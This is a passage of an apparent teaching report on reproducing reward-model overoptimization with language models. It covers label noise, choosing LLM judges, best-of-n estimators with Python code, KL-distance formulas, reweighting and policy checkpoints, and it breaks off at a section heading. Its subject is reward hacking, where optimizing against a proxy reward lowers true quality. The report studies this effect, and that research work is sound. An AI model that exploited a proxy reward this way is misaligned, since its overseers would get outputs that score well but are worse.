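The fall appears when the effective amount of data approaches about 2,000 comparisons, the floor in the 2022 experiment. The models and prompts were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how a quarter of the labels can have such a large effect.

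The 2022 experiment had plenty of clean data, but its proxies were smaller than AlpacaFarm's and its longest sweep went much further. AlpacaFarm's proxy started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the policy, and its sweep stopped at 1,024. A proxy of that size can imitate a single GPT-4 prompt fairly easily, so the gold reward may have peaked beyond the end of the sweep.

Coste and colleagues used 25 per cent label noise when they reproduced the 2022 best-of-n curves with open models, because they found the fall in gold reward hard to see without it, even at n = 12,500. But when they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean data with different random seeds, some still overoptimized, while the one with the highest validation loss did not. A class should train proxies with at least three seeds before it concludes anything about the effect of noise.

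### How well current models imitate human disagreement

Models have become better judges since 2023, but not necessarily better at simulating a group of human annotators. *AlpacaEval*, the evaluation tool that grew out of AlpacaFarm, recommends annotators with a variance below about 0.2, but notes that variance can be desirable for simulating people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges tend to agree with each other more than human annotators do, so they can miss real differences of opinion.

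Adding models to a pool helps less than adding independent annotators would, because the models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed does not remove the shared errors. In coursework, the shared errors become part of the gold reward, but a pool of 13 models produces much less disagreement than 13 people would.

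A pool of simulated annotators may still disagree on the same examples that human annotators do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that also divided human coders. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in human preference labels, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. By contrast, flipping labels at a uniform rate corrupts obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

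Asking one model to predict how people would split produces a more realistic kind of noise. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They either asked a model what proportion of annotators would choose a label, or sampled its verdict ten times and counted. The stated proportion tracked human disagreement better in 95 per cent of 120 matched settings, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's choice.

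Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons on the most contested items. For chatbot preferences, adding worked examples to the prompt also made the predictions worse. An instructor should therefore use an ordinary chat model without examples, but have it write out its reasoning before answering, which improved the predictions. The response with the higher predicted proportion becomes the gold winner, and the training label is drawn at random with that proportion as the probability of choosing that response. Aouad and colleagues drew labels from gold scores in a similar way, and a third of the drawn labels differed from the clean ones.

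### Choosing a judge in late 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn Davinci003, so the original pool can't be rebuilt, and there is little reason to try. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, and the table shows a selection of them. Agreement is with expert verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, excluding ties. Position bias is how far the first response's share of wins is from one half when each pair appears in both orders. The costs assume 700 input tokens per comparison at April 2026 list prices.

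| Judge | Agreement with people | Position bias | Input cost per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.037 | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.192 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.125 | $0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 0.004 | $0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.041 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.004 | $3.50 |

Newer models exist, but a class gains little from them because the judge only has to be consistent and clearly stronger than the proxy. GPT-oss 120B and Kimi K2.5 have downloadable weights, so the class doesn't have to depend on one hosted service. The agreement figures are much higher than AlpacaFarm's 65 per cent mainly because MT-Bench is an easier task. It compares answers from different chatbots, while the pairs in this exercise come from one policy and are often very similar. Even on MT-Bench, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where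 1 is perfect) was only 0.38 to 0.51 across the 21 judges.

The prices cover input only, which is reasonable for a judge that replies with a single letter. A judge that reasons at length first can cost several times as much. With short replies, it would cost about $4 with GPT-oss 120B or $16 with Kimi K2.5 to label 10,000 training pairs and judge the winners at eleven values of n on 805 instructions, running every comparison in both orders.

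The judge should come from a different model family than the policy. AlpacaFarm's annotators favoured responses from their own underlying model, a bias that would distort the gold reward.

### Response order and length

AlpacaFarm randomized the order of responses because its annotators tended to prefer whichever came first. Current judges can have the opposite bias, and its strength depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed when the order was swapped on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times, even though its bias on MT-Bench is small. The instructor should test the judge on a hundred of the class's own pairs in both orders.

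Randomizing the order of the responses stops the proxy from learning the position bias, but turns the bias into label noise. If order alone decides the verdict for a share q of the pairs, randomizing it makes those labels random, and about q/2 of all labels are wrong. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts after a swap on 78.7 per cent of pairs in one dataset of long responses. That would be a noise rate of about 39 per cent, not counting any labels flipped deliberately.

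It is safer to ask for a verdict in both orders and accept it only if the two agree. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends on how close the two responses are, so discarding the pairs with conflicting verdicts would make the training data easier than the real task. The instructor can keep those pairs in the training set with a randomly chosen winner, leave them out of the validation set, and report their share as the baseline noise.

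A bias towards length or formatting can hide the fall if the judge and the proxy share it. Best-of-16 increased the average response length in AlpacaFarm from 278 to 570 characters. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used only one rubric. *AlpacaEval* reports larger effects with older judges. When two responses differed by more than 30 characters, people preferred the longer one 64 per cent of the time, and a judge based on Llama 3 70B did so 79 per cent of the time. It recommends a limit of about 70 per cent, which is also reasonable for a class.

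### A noise setting that students can change

The instructor should collect the verdicts once, at temperature 0, and give every student the same file. Each row needs the prompt, both responses, the verdict in each order, and the exact model version. Sampling at temperature 1 would add an amount of noise that nobody could control. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

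The file should also give each pair a fixed random number between 0 and 1. To set a noise rate of ε, students flip every label whose number is below ε. Two students with the same setting then have identical data. Every label flipped at 10 per cent is also flipped at 25 per cent, so a change in the curve can't come from a fresh draw of flips. Rates of 0, 10, 25 and 35 per cent cover the range in which AlpacaFarm's curve changed shape. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent, so students should treat the two higher settings as a way to make the fall in gold reward easier to produce, not as typical datasets.

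Students should measure the proxy's accuracy on unflipped validation labels, because flipped labels understate it. With 25 per cent of labels flipped, a proxy that is right 70 per cent of the time appears right only 60 per cent of the time, and a perfect one scores only 75 per cent. The damage from noisy training labels can look mild when accuracy is measured on clean ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with half of its labels randomized still scored 75.7 per cent on the RewardBench test, compared with 53.2 per cent when all the labels were random.

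Students who finish early can try to correct for the noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula for a related training method that also works with the Bradley–Terry loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.25, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean labels, so the correction removes the bias the noise introduces. It can't recover the information lost to the flips, and the larger weights make training less stable. If the gold reward still falls early even with the correction, the likely cause is too little usable data.

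## Running the best-of-n sweep and plotting it against KL distance

Once a class has a trained proxy, a gold reward and some test prompts, it can make the best-of-n plot with one round of generation, two rounds of scoring and a few seconds of arithmetic on a laptop.

### One pool for every n

The sweep has five steps:

1. Draw a pool of N responses from the reference policy for each test prompt, where N is at least the largest n in the sweep.
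2. Score every response with the proxy and with the gold reward, and put both on the common scale.
3. Sort each prompt's pool by proxy reward, lowest first.
4. For each n, compute the average gold reward that best-of-n would get from this pool.
5. Average over the prompts and plot the result against KL distance.

A student can use one pool of 1,024 responses per prompt for every n, doubling from 1 to 1,024. Drawing fresh responses at each n would take 2,047 per prompt, about twice as many, and would give a worse estimate at every n except the last, because each n would have only one winner. Nakano et al. describe the pooled method in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), and Gao et al., Coste et al. and Aouad et al. all use it.

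The method considers every possible group of n responses from the pool, finds the one with the highest proxy reward in each group, and averages the gold rewards of these winners. Nobody has to list the groups. Let rank 1 be the lowest proxy reward and rank N the highest. The response with rank i wins a group if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all have lower ranks. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n). The weight of the response is therefore

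w_i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

and the estimate is the sum of w_i × gold_i over the pool. Each group is a fair draw of n responses from the reference policy, so the estimate is unbiased.

The four invented responses from the start of the report had gold rewards of 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.4, in order of proxy reward. With N = 4 the weights are:

| Rank | Gold reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
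|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated gold reward | | 0.675 | 0.733 | 0.575 | 0.400 |

The gold reward peaked at n = 3 with the responses in the order they were generated, but at n = 2 when averaged over all possible orders.

Computing the binomials directly fails for large pools, because C(8192, 4096) has more than 2,000 digits. Working down from the top of the ranking, where the weight is n/N, is easier. Each weight below that is the one above it multiplied by (i − n)/(i − 1), where i is the rank of the one above.

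```python
import numpy as np

def best_of_n_curves(proxy, values, ns):
    """proxy and values have one row per prompt, one column per response."""
    N = proxy.shape[1]
    order = np.argsort(proxy, axis=1)
    values = np.take_along_axis(values, order, axis=1)
    curves = []
    for n in ns:
        w = np.zeros(N)
        w[N - 1] = n / N
        for i in range(N, n, -1):
            w[i - 2] = w[i - 1] * (i - n) / (i - 1)
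        curves.append(values @ w)
    return np.stack(curves, axis=1)   # one row per prompt, one column per n
```

Two checks catch most coding mistakes. The weights must add up to 1 at every n, and the average rank of the winner, the sum of w_i × i, must equal n(N + 1)/(n + 1). In the example with n = 2, the sum and the formula both give 3.33.

Students get the gold line by passing the gold rewards as `values`, and the proxy line by passing the proxy rewards. They can also pass the length of each response, or a column that is 1 if the response hit the token limit and 0 otherwise, to see how long the winners are and how often they are cut off at every n, without generating more responses.

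Identical responses should stay in the test pool, even though Aouad and colleagues exclude them from training pairs. If a response makes up 5 per cent of the pool, the reference policy gives it about 5 per cent of the time, so deleting the copies would change the policy under test. If different responses tie on proxy reward, the code breaks the tie without using the gold reward, which is harmless unless someone has already sorted the file by gold reward.

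A class that uses simulated annotators can't afford to judge every response in the pool. Instead, it can draw one response at each n, using the weights as probabilities, and send only that response to the judge. The estimate is noisier but still unbiased, and eleven values of n need at most eleven comparisons per prompt.

*WebGPT* took its second score from another learned model, trained on a separate part of the human data. This model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected its scores to be too high at larger n because selection would eventually exploit errors that both models shared, a problem that a class with a true gold reward avoids.

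### From n to KL distance

The horizontal axis needs the KL distance at each n. For each response, u is the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower proxy reward. If no two responses tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a response from the reference policy.

The winner has the largest of n independent values of u. That maximum is below a given u only if all n draws are, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives a density of nu^(n − 1), compared with 1 under the reference policy. Best-of-n selects only by proxy rank, so it multiplies each response's probability by nu^(n − 1).

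The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For a winner, u^n is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in d from doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
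| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.14 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 0.12 |

The cost of a sweep doubles with each doubling of n, but the last column shrinks.

### When responses repeat

In its post on the formula, OpenAI assumes that each individual response has zero probability, but strictly speaking, every response from a language model has a probability above zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL distance, and that the error can grow without limit.

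In the simplest case, a prompt has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n, so as n grows, the probability of the better one rises from 1/2 towards 1. Because that probability can at most double, the KL distance can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula log n − (n−1)/n already gives 0.81 nats at n = 5 and keeps rising with n.

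The same happens in the three-response exercise, where the exact distance is 1.01 nats at n = 16 and 3.86 nats at n = 256, while the formula gives 1.84 and 4.55. The exact distance can't exceed log 50, or 3.91 nats, because the response with the highest proxy reward has a probability of 0.02. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots another three-output case, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The exact distance there can't exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, but the formula gives a higher value from n = 54.

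Repeats stretch the horizontal axis, so the gold estimates appear to peak at a larger KL distance than the true one. They don't change the estimates or the n at which the peak occurs.

Whether this matters depends on the prompts. If a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, its probability is e^(−60), so it won't be sampled twice at any realistic n. Repeats are more likely with short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?", and for prompts of this kind the formula was already loose at around n = 20. However, they picked the four prompts to illustrate the problem, and in one of the two tests the reward was the response's own probability, which guarantees that the winner is a common response. A trained proxy may favour rarer responses, which could make the formula's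 error smaller.

Students can check their own pools by counting duplicates. Let c be the probability that two independent responses are identical, estimated by the share of identical pairs in the pool. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula overestimates the KL distance by at most 2n(n − 1)c. A pool of 1,024 contains 523,776 pairs, so five identical pairs give an estimated c of about 0.00001. The error at n = 64 is then at most about 0.08 nats. At n = 256 the limit is 1.3 nats, which is too loose to rule out a large error.

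For prompts with many repeats, the same researchers offer a better estimate. It needs ε, the probability that the reference policy gives to the winning response:

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε)

When nε is tiny, this estimate reduces to the usual formula. When nε is large, it approaches the ceiling, log(1/ε). In the three-response exercise at n = 16, it averages 1.02 nats over the possible winners, compared with the exact value of 1.01. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that on average it never falls below the true value. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no exception.

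Most generation software can report the log-probabilities needed to calculate ε. They have to come from the distribution the class sampled from, including its temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens. It is simpler to leave out prompts with many duplicates, as long as the class chooses which prompts to drop before it looks at any gold rewards.

### Why the right-hand end is unreliable

At n = N the only group is the whole pool, so the estimate depends on one response per prompt, and just below n = N it depends on a handful. The table shows this for a pool of 1,024. The "effective number" is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same noise, and it is about 2N/n − 1 except at very small n. The last column assumes 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 for the gold rewards of responses with similar proxy ranks, and excludes real differences between prompts.

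| n | Weight of the top response | Effective number of responses | Standard error over 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | about 120 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 6.3% | 31 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 25% | 7 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 50% | 3 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |

At n = 16, pooling all 1,024 responses does nearly twice as well as splitting them into 64 groups of 16. At n = 1,024, pooling has no advantage.

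The noise is easy to miss because the curve looks smooth. If the top response for one prompt happens to be terrible, it has half the weight at n = 512 and a quarter at n = 256, so it pulls the curve down gradually over several points, much as real overoptimization would. Plotting more values of n makes the curve look smoother but adds no evidence, because all the points come from the same responses.

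The published sweeps have the same weakness at their last points but use more prompts to offset it. Coste and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts at n = 12,500, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 on the assumption above. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts and increased n to their full pool size of 8,192, where the standard error would be about 0.09. A class can plot its curve up to n = N, but should draw the part beyond N/2 as a dashed line and not base any conclusion on it.

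### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is the simplest way to put an interval around the curve. Students draw 100 rows with replacement from the 100 that the code above returns, one per prompt, and average them into a new curve. They repeat this 10,000 times. The interval at each n covers the middle 95 per cent of the new curves' values. Each draw must take a prompt's whole row, because the estimates at different n share the same responses and comparisons between them must account for that.

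Resampling the responses within each pool instead fails for best-of-n. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) explains that the top response appears in about 63 per cent of resampled pools and wins whenever it appears. The resampled winners therefore vary far too little, and they can never include a response better than the best one already in the pool. Drawing groups of n from the pool with replacement causes a related error in the curve itself, because at n = N it would pick the top response only 63 per cent of the time.

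The number of independent observations is the number of prompts. A student with 100 prompts and 1,024 responses to each has 100 observations, and treating them as 102,400 would make the intervals far too narrow. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model answered each test question five times, and averages the five results for each question before running the bootstrap.

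Small sets of prompts need extra care. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 items and a true accuracy of 80 per cent or more, 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for accuracy often contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data worked better. The result applies most directly to exercises with an answer key, where the gold reward is 0 or 1, but 50 prompts is a sensible minimum for any sweep.

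Students should also compute a confidence interval for the fall in gold reward. To do this, they should subtract the gold reward at a large n from the gold reward at the peak for each prompt, then bootstrap the differences. Comparing two separate intervals by eye is less sensitive because it ignores that both rewards were measured on the same prompts.

The highest point on a noisy curve is partly the highest by luck, so measuring the fall from it overestimates the true fall on average. Even a flat curve with noise shows a fall after its maximum. Students can avoid this bias by finding the peak on half of the prompts, measuring the fall on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. If the instructor has run a pilot, fixing the two values of n to compare in advance is simpler.

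The position of the peak is harder to estimate precisely than the size of the fall, because the curve is flat near the top. With 100 prompts and a true peak at n = 32, an interval from n = 16 to n = 128 would not be surprising. Students can compute this interval by recording the n at which each bootstrapped curve peaks. They should get intervals for the fitted constants α and β the same way, by refitting to each bootstrapped curve, because the standard errors from a curve-fitting program assume independent points and will be too small.

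All of these intervals describe one proxy, so the class still needs a separate curve for each random seed.

### Sampling settings and axes

Temperature 1 is a good default, and Coste and colleagues also use it. A lower temperature makes the responses more alike, so best-of-n has less to choose from and the KL formula becomes less accurate.

Unlike Aouad and colleagues, Coste and colleagues use a top-p of 0.9, so at each step the policy samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. Over 200 tokens, this rules out most of the strange responses that the full distribution would sometimes produce. A proxy probably overrates those responses, so a class that wants an early turning point should leave top-p at 1.

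Limiting responses to 256 new tokens, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, reduces computation, but the class should plot the share of selected responses that were cut off below its gold reward curve. If that share rises with n, the proxy may be favoring responses that reach the limit, and part of the fall in gold reward would come from their missing endings.

The best choice for the horizontal axis is d, with the values of n written along the top. Gao et al. and Coste et al. effectively do this by plotting KL distance on a square-root scale. A curve that follows the published best-of-n formula is then a parabola, so students can judge the fit by eye. Aouad et al. use a logarithmic axis for n, which makes the right-hand end easier to read by giving every doubling the same width, but the curve is no longer a parabola.

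The gold and proxy reward lines should share one vertical axis. Coste and colleagues put gold reward on the left axis and proxy reward on the right, which shows the direction of each line clearly. But the distance between the lines then depends on how the plotting program scales the two axes, so it doesn't measure the gap between proxy and gold reward.

A few of the selected responses belong beside the plot, taken from n = 1, the gold reward's peak and the largest n, so students can see how the responses change as gold reward falls. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, one prompt asked for the nearest airport to Seattle. Out of 12,500 responses, one proxy chose a garbled answer that named the right airport and then described direct flights there from San Francisco.

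### A sweep for one class session

The budget for one graphics card allowed 102,400 test responses, which the instructor can generate and score with the gold model overnight. The instructor still has to decide how to divide them between prompts and responses per prompt. Using more responses per prompt extends the curve to larger KL distances but leaves fewer prompts to average over, which makes the whole curve noisier.

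The table gives the latest turning point that each division could reliably detect. These values hold if the gold curve has α = 1, gold rewards vary as in the earlier table, and the fall differs between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Reliably" means an 80 per cent chance that a 95 per cent interval for the fall excludes zero, which requires a true fall of about 2.8 standard errors. With a true fall of 2 standard errors, the interval would include zero about half the time.

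| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Best n at which to measure the fall | Latest detectable turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 256 | 256 | n = 24 (2.2 nats) |
| 200 | 512 | 256 | n = 28 (2.4 nats) |
| 100 | 1,024 | 512 | n = 30 (2.4 nats) |
| 25 | 4,096 | 1,024 | n = 28 (2.4 nats) |

How the samples are divided between prompts and responses per prompt hardly matters for detecting a fall in gold reward, but 25 prompts are too few for a reliable bootstrap. With 100 prompts and 1,024 responses each, the class gets a usable interval and sees the curve out to nearly 6 nats. The fall is easier to detect at n = 512 than at n = 1,024 because the noise is much smaller, even though the gold reward has dropped less.

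This sweep can therefore detect turning points from n = 2 to about n = 30, or 0.2 to 2.4 nats. A peak at n = 2 is detectable because, with α = 1, the gold reward rises by 0.22 from its starting level, and the standard error of that rise is only about 0.03. The upper limit depends on the proxy. If α is 0.6 instead of 1, the gold reward rises and falls less steeply, and the limit drops to about n = 18.

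Later turning points quickly require too many responses. In the earlier example, which peaks at n = 147, pools of 1,024 would require about 3,000 prompts. Pools of 8,192 would need only about 200 because the curve has more room to fall after its peak, but that is still 1.6 million responses, 16 times the class budget. Weakening the proxy would require far fewer responses.

The instructor should run a pilot with one proxy before the session. If its gold reward is still rising at n = 64, students are unlikely to see it fall, and the instructor can use fewer training comparisons or flip more labels without generating a new test pool.

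In a two-hour session with a graphics card for each student or group, the timetable could look like this:

| Step | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the proxy | 10,000 comparisons | 12 min |
| Write and check the estimator while the proxy trains and scores | The four-response example, then the shared file | No extra time |
| Score the validation and test responses with the proxy | 103,400 responses | 21 min |
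| Compute the curves at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 | 100 rows of 11 values | Seconds |
| Bootstrap over prompts | 10,000 resamples | Seconds |
| Read winners for ten prompts at n = 1, 16 and 512 | 30 responses | 20 min |

Students can use the remaining hour or so for plotting, discussion and a second proxy. If the instructor supplies a file of proxy and gold rewards, a class without graphics cards can use laptops for everything except training and scoring. The file has 102,400 rows and takes up only a few megabytes without the response texts. At n = 16 there is no single winner to read, so for the last step students draw one winner per prompt and n, using the weights as probabilities.

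## Repeating the sweep with reweighted samples and policy training

Students can also use the scores from the best-of-n sweep to reweight the same responses. This approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training anything.

### Reweighting the pool

Training with a penalty of strength β looks for the policy with the highest value of average proxy reward minus β times KL distance. Let λ = 1/β, and let Z be the average of exp(λ × proxy reward) over the reference policy's responses. Now define a target policy T by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(λ × proxy reward) / Z. Writing out the KL distance between any policy q and T, then rearranging, gives

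average proxy reward of q − β × (KL distance of q from the reference) = β log Z − β × (KL distance of q from T)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The KL distance in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals T, so T is the best possible result of the training.

In a pool of N responses, each stands for 1/N of the reference policy's probability. If p_i and g_i are the proxy and gold rewards of response i, then

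w_i = exp(λp_i) / (sum of exp(λp_j) over the pool)

weighted gold reward = sum of w_i × g_i

KL = log N + sum of w_i × log w_i

Students raise λ from zero, using the same λ for every prompt, and average the gold reward and the KL distance over prompts. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's proxy scores doesn't change the weights. If the proxy scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the KL distance is about λ²/2, so evenly spaced values of λ give evenly spaced values of d.

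```python
def reweighted_curves(proxy, gold, lams):
    """Returns gold, proxy, KL and effective number for each prompt."""
    N = proxy.shape[1]
    out = []
    for lam in lams:
        z = lam * proxy
        w = np.exp(z - z.max(axis=1, keepdims=True))
        w = w / w.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
        kl = np.log(N) + (w * np.log(w + 1e-300)).sum(axis=1)
        out.append([(w * gold).sum(axis=1), (w * proxy).sum(axis=1),
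                    kl, 1 / (w ** 2).sum(axis=1)])
    return np.array(out)
```

The toy case in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, where proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, is a good test of the code. At λ = 5, a large pool of such rewards should give a mean proxy reward of 0.807 and a KL distance of 0.650 nats.

To illustrate the method with the three-response exercise, suppose a pool of 100 responses has 49 copies of A (proxy 0.62, gold 0.9), 49 of B (proxy 0.48, gold 0.6) and two of C (proxy 0.64, gold 0.4).

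| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.640 | 0.404 | 3.84 |

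The gold reward rises and falls as it did under best-of-n, but its peak is slightly higher (0.862 instead of 0.844). Reweighting depends on the size of the proxy scores, and C's is only 0.02 higher than A's, so C gets most of the weight only late in the sweep. Raising C's proxy reward to 64 would not change the best-of-n results, but it would give C 92 per cent of the weight at λ = 0.1. A few extreme proxy scores can therefore dominate a reweighted curve, so students should check the highest scores in each pool before trusting the curve.

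Aouad and colleagues reweighted their pools of 8,192 responses in this way to check their law for the effect of more comparisons. The law fitted almost equally well under both methods, with R² values within 0.01 of each other in all five settings. They did not train any policies.

### What a finite pool can't reach

The KL distance can't exceed log N, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one response. That limit is 6.9 nats for a pool of 1,024 and 9.0 for one of 8,192. The curve becomes unreliable well before the limit, because the effective number of responses, 1 / (sum of w_i²), is at most N × e^(−KL). For a pool of 1,024, that bound is 51 at 3 nats, 19 at 4 nats and 7 at 5 nats. A class could draw the curve as a dashed line once the average effective number drops below 10.

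*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that sampling from a pool with these weights gives a result within ε nats of the ideal policy, as long as the proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is at most log(1 + 4Nε). For a pool of N = 1,024 and an error of 0.1 nats, λ can be at most about 6. Quadrupling the pool raises this limit only to about 7.4.

Reweighted and best-of-n curves can share a KL axis because both methods change a response's probability only according to its proxy score. At any KL distance, no policy has a higher average proxy reward than the reweighted one, so if the reweighted proxy curve falls below the best-of-n curve, the code has a bug. For this check, students should also compute the best-of-n KL distance from the pool weights, because the formula log n − (n − 1)/n can give a different value. At n = N = 1,024, the weights give 6.93 nats and the formula gives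 5.93. Either method could have the higher gold reward.

### Training a policy and saving checkpoints

A trained policy can also reach responses that would never turn up in a pool of 1,024. To include these, students train a policy against the proxy and treat its saved checkpoints as the points of a sweep:

1. Freeze the proxy and train the policy against it with no KL penalty, saving about 12 checkpoints. Since KL distance then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found, checkpoints at equal intervals are roughly evenly spaced in d.
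2. From each checkpoint, and from the reference policy, sample 16 new responses to each of the 100 test prompts, with the same temperature and length limit as before.
3. Score them with the proxy and the gold model, using the common scale from the best-of-n sweep.
4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL distance from the same responses.
5. Repeat the run with a KL penalty, and repeat both versions with different random seeds.

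The rewards in the training log cannot replace steps 2 and 3, because those rewards come from training prompts and some software subtracts the penalty before logging them.

The pool can help choose the penalty. If the reweighted gold reward peaks at λ = 2 on the proxy's original scale, the best penalty should be near β = 0.5, and a long run at β = 0.1 should go well past the peak. These estimates are rough because training rarely reaches the ideal policy.

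Students can plot gold reward against d for both runs on the same axes to test the 2022 finding that a penalty works like early stopping. If that holds for their setup, the points from both runs will lie on one curve, and the penalised run will stop earlier along it. If the penalised run has a higher gold reward at the same d, the penalty has an effect beyond early stopping.

### Estimating the KL distance

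For each sampled response, students add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the checkpoint and subtract the same sum under the reference policy. They then average the differences over all responses. The sums must include the token that ends the response and must not be divided by the number of tokens, since 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

The estimate is unbiased, but the difference for a single reply can be negative. In the earlier example with two replies, where optimization raised one reply's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference is 0.59 for that reply and −1.61 for the other. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is the true value of 0.37.

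Many training libraries use a version, proposed by John Schulman, that can't go negative. It adds the ratio of the reference probability to the checkpoint probability, minus 1. In the example the two values become 0.14 and 2.39, which still average 0.37. But the ratio is very large when a checkpoint produces a response that training has made unlikely but that is still likely under the reference policy.

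*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares these methods on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the ordinary estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Schulman's version gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, and the researchers attribute its bias to numerical instability.

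Their own method computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and sums these over the response. It reduced the standard deviation to 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. It needs no extra passes through either model, but it does need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which some generation software doesn't return. The ordinary estimate is good enough for a class, because at the noise level in that experiment, 1,600 responses would give a standard error of about 0.09 nats.

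All of these methods need responses from the checkpoint under test. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that Schulman's version does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction if the tokens come from any other source. Students therefore can't reuse the best-of-n pool or an earlier checkpoint's responses here.

### Comparing a trained policy with best-of-n

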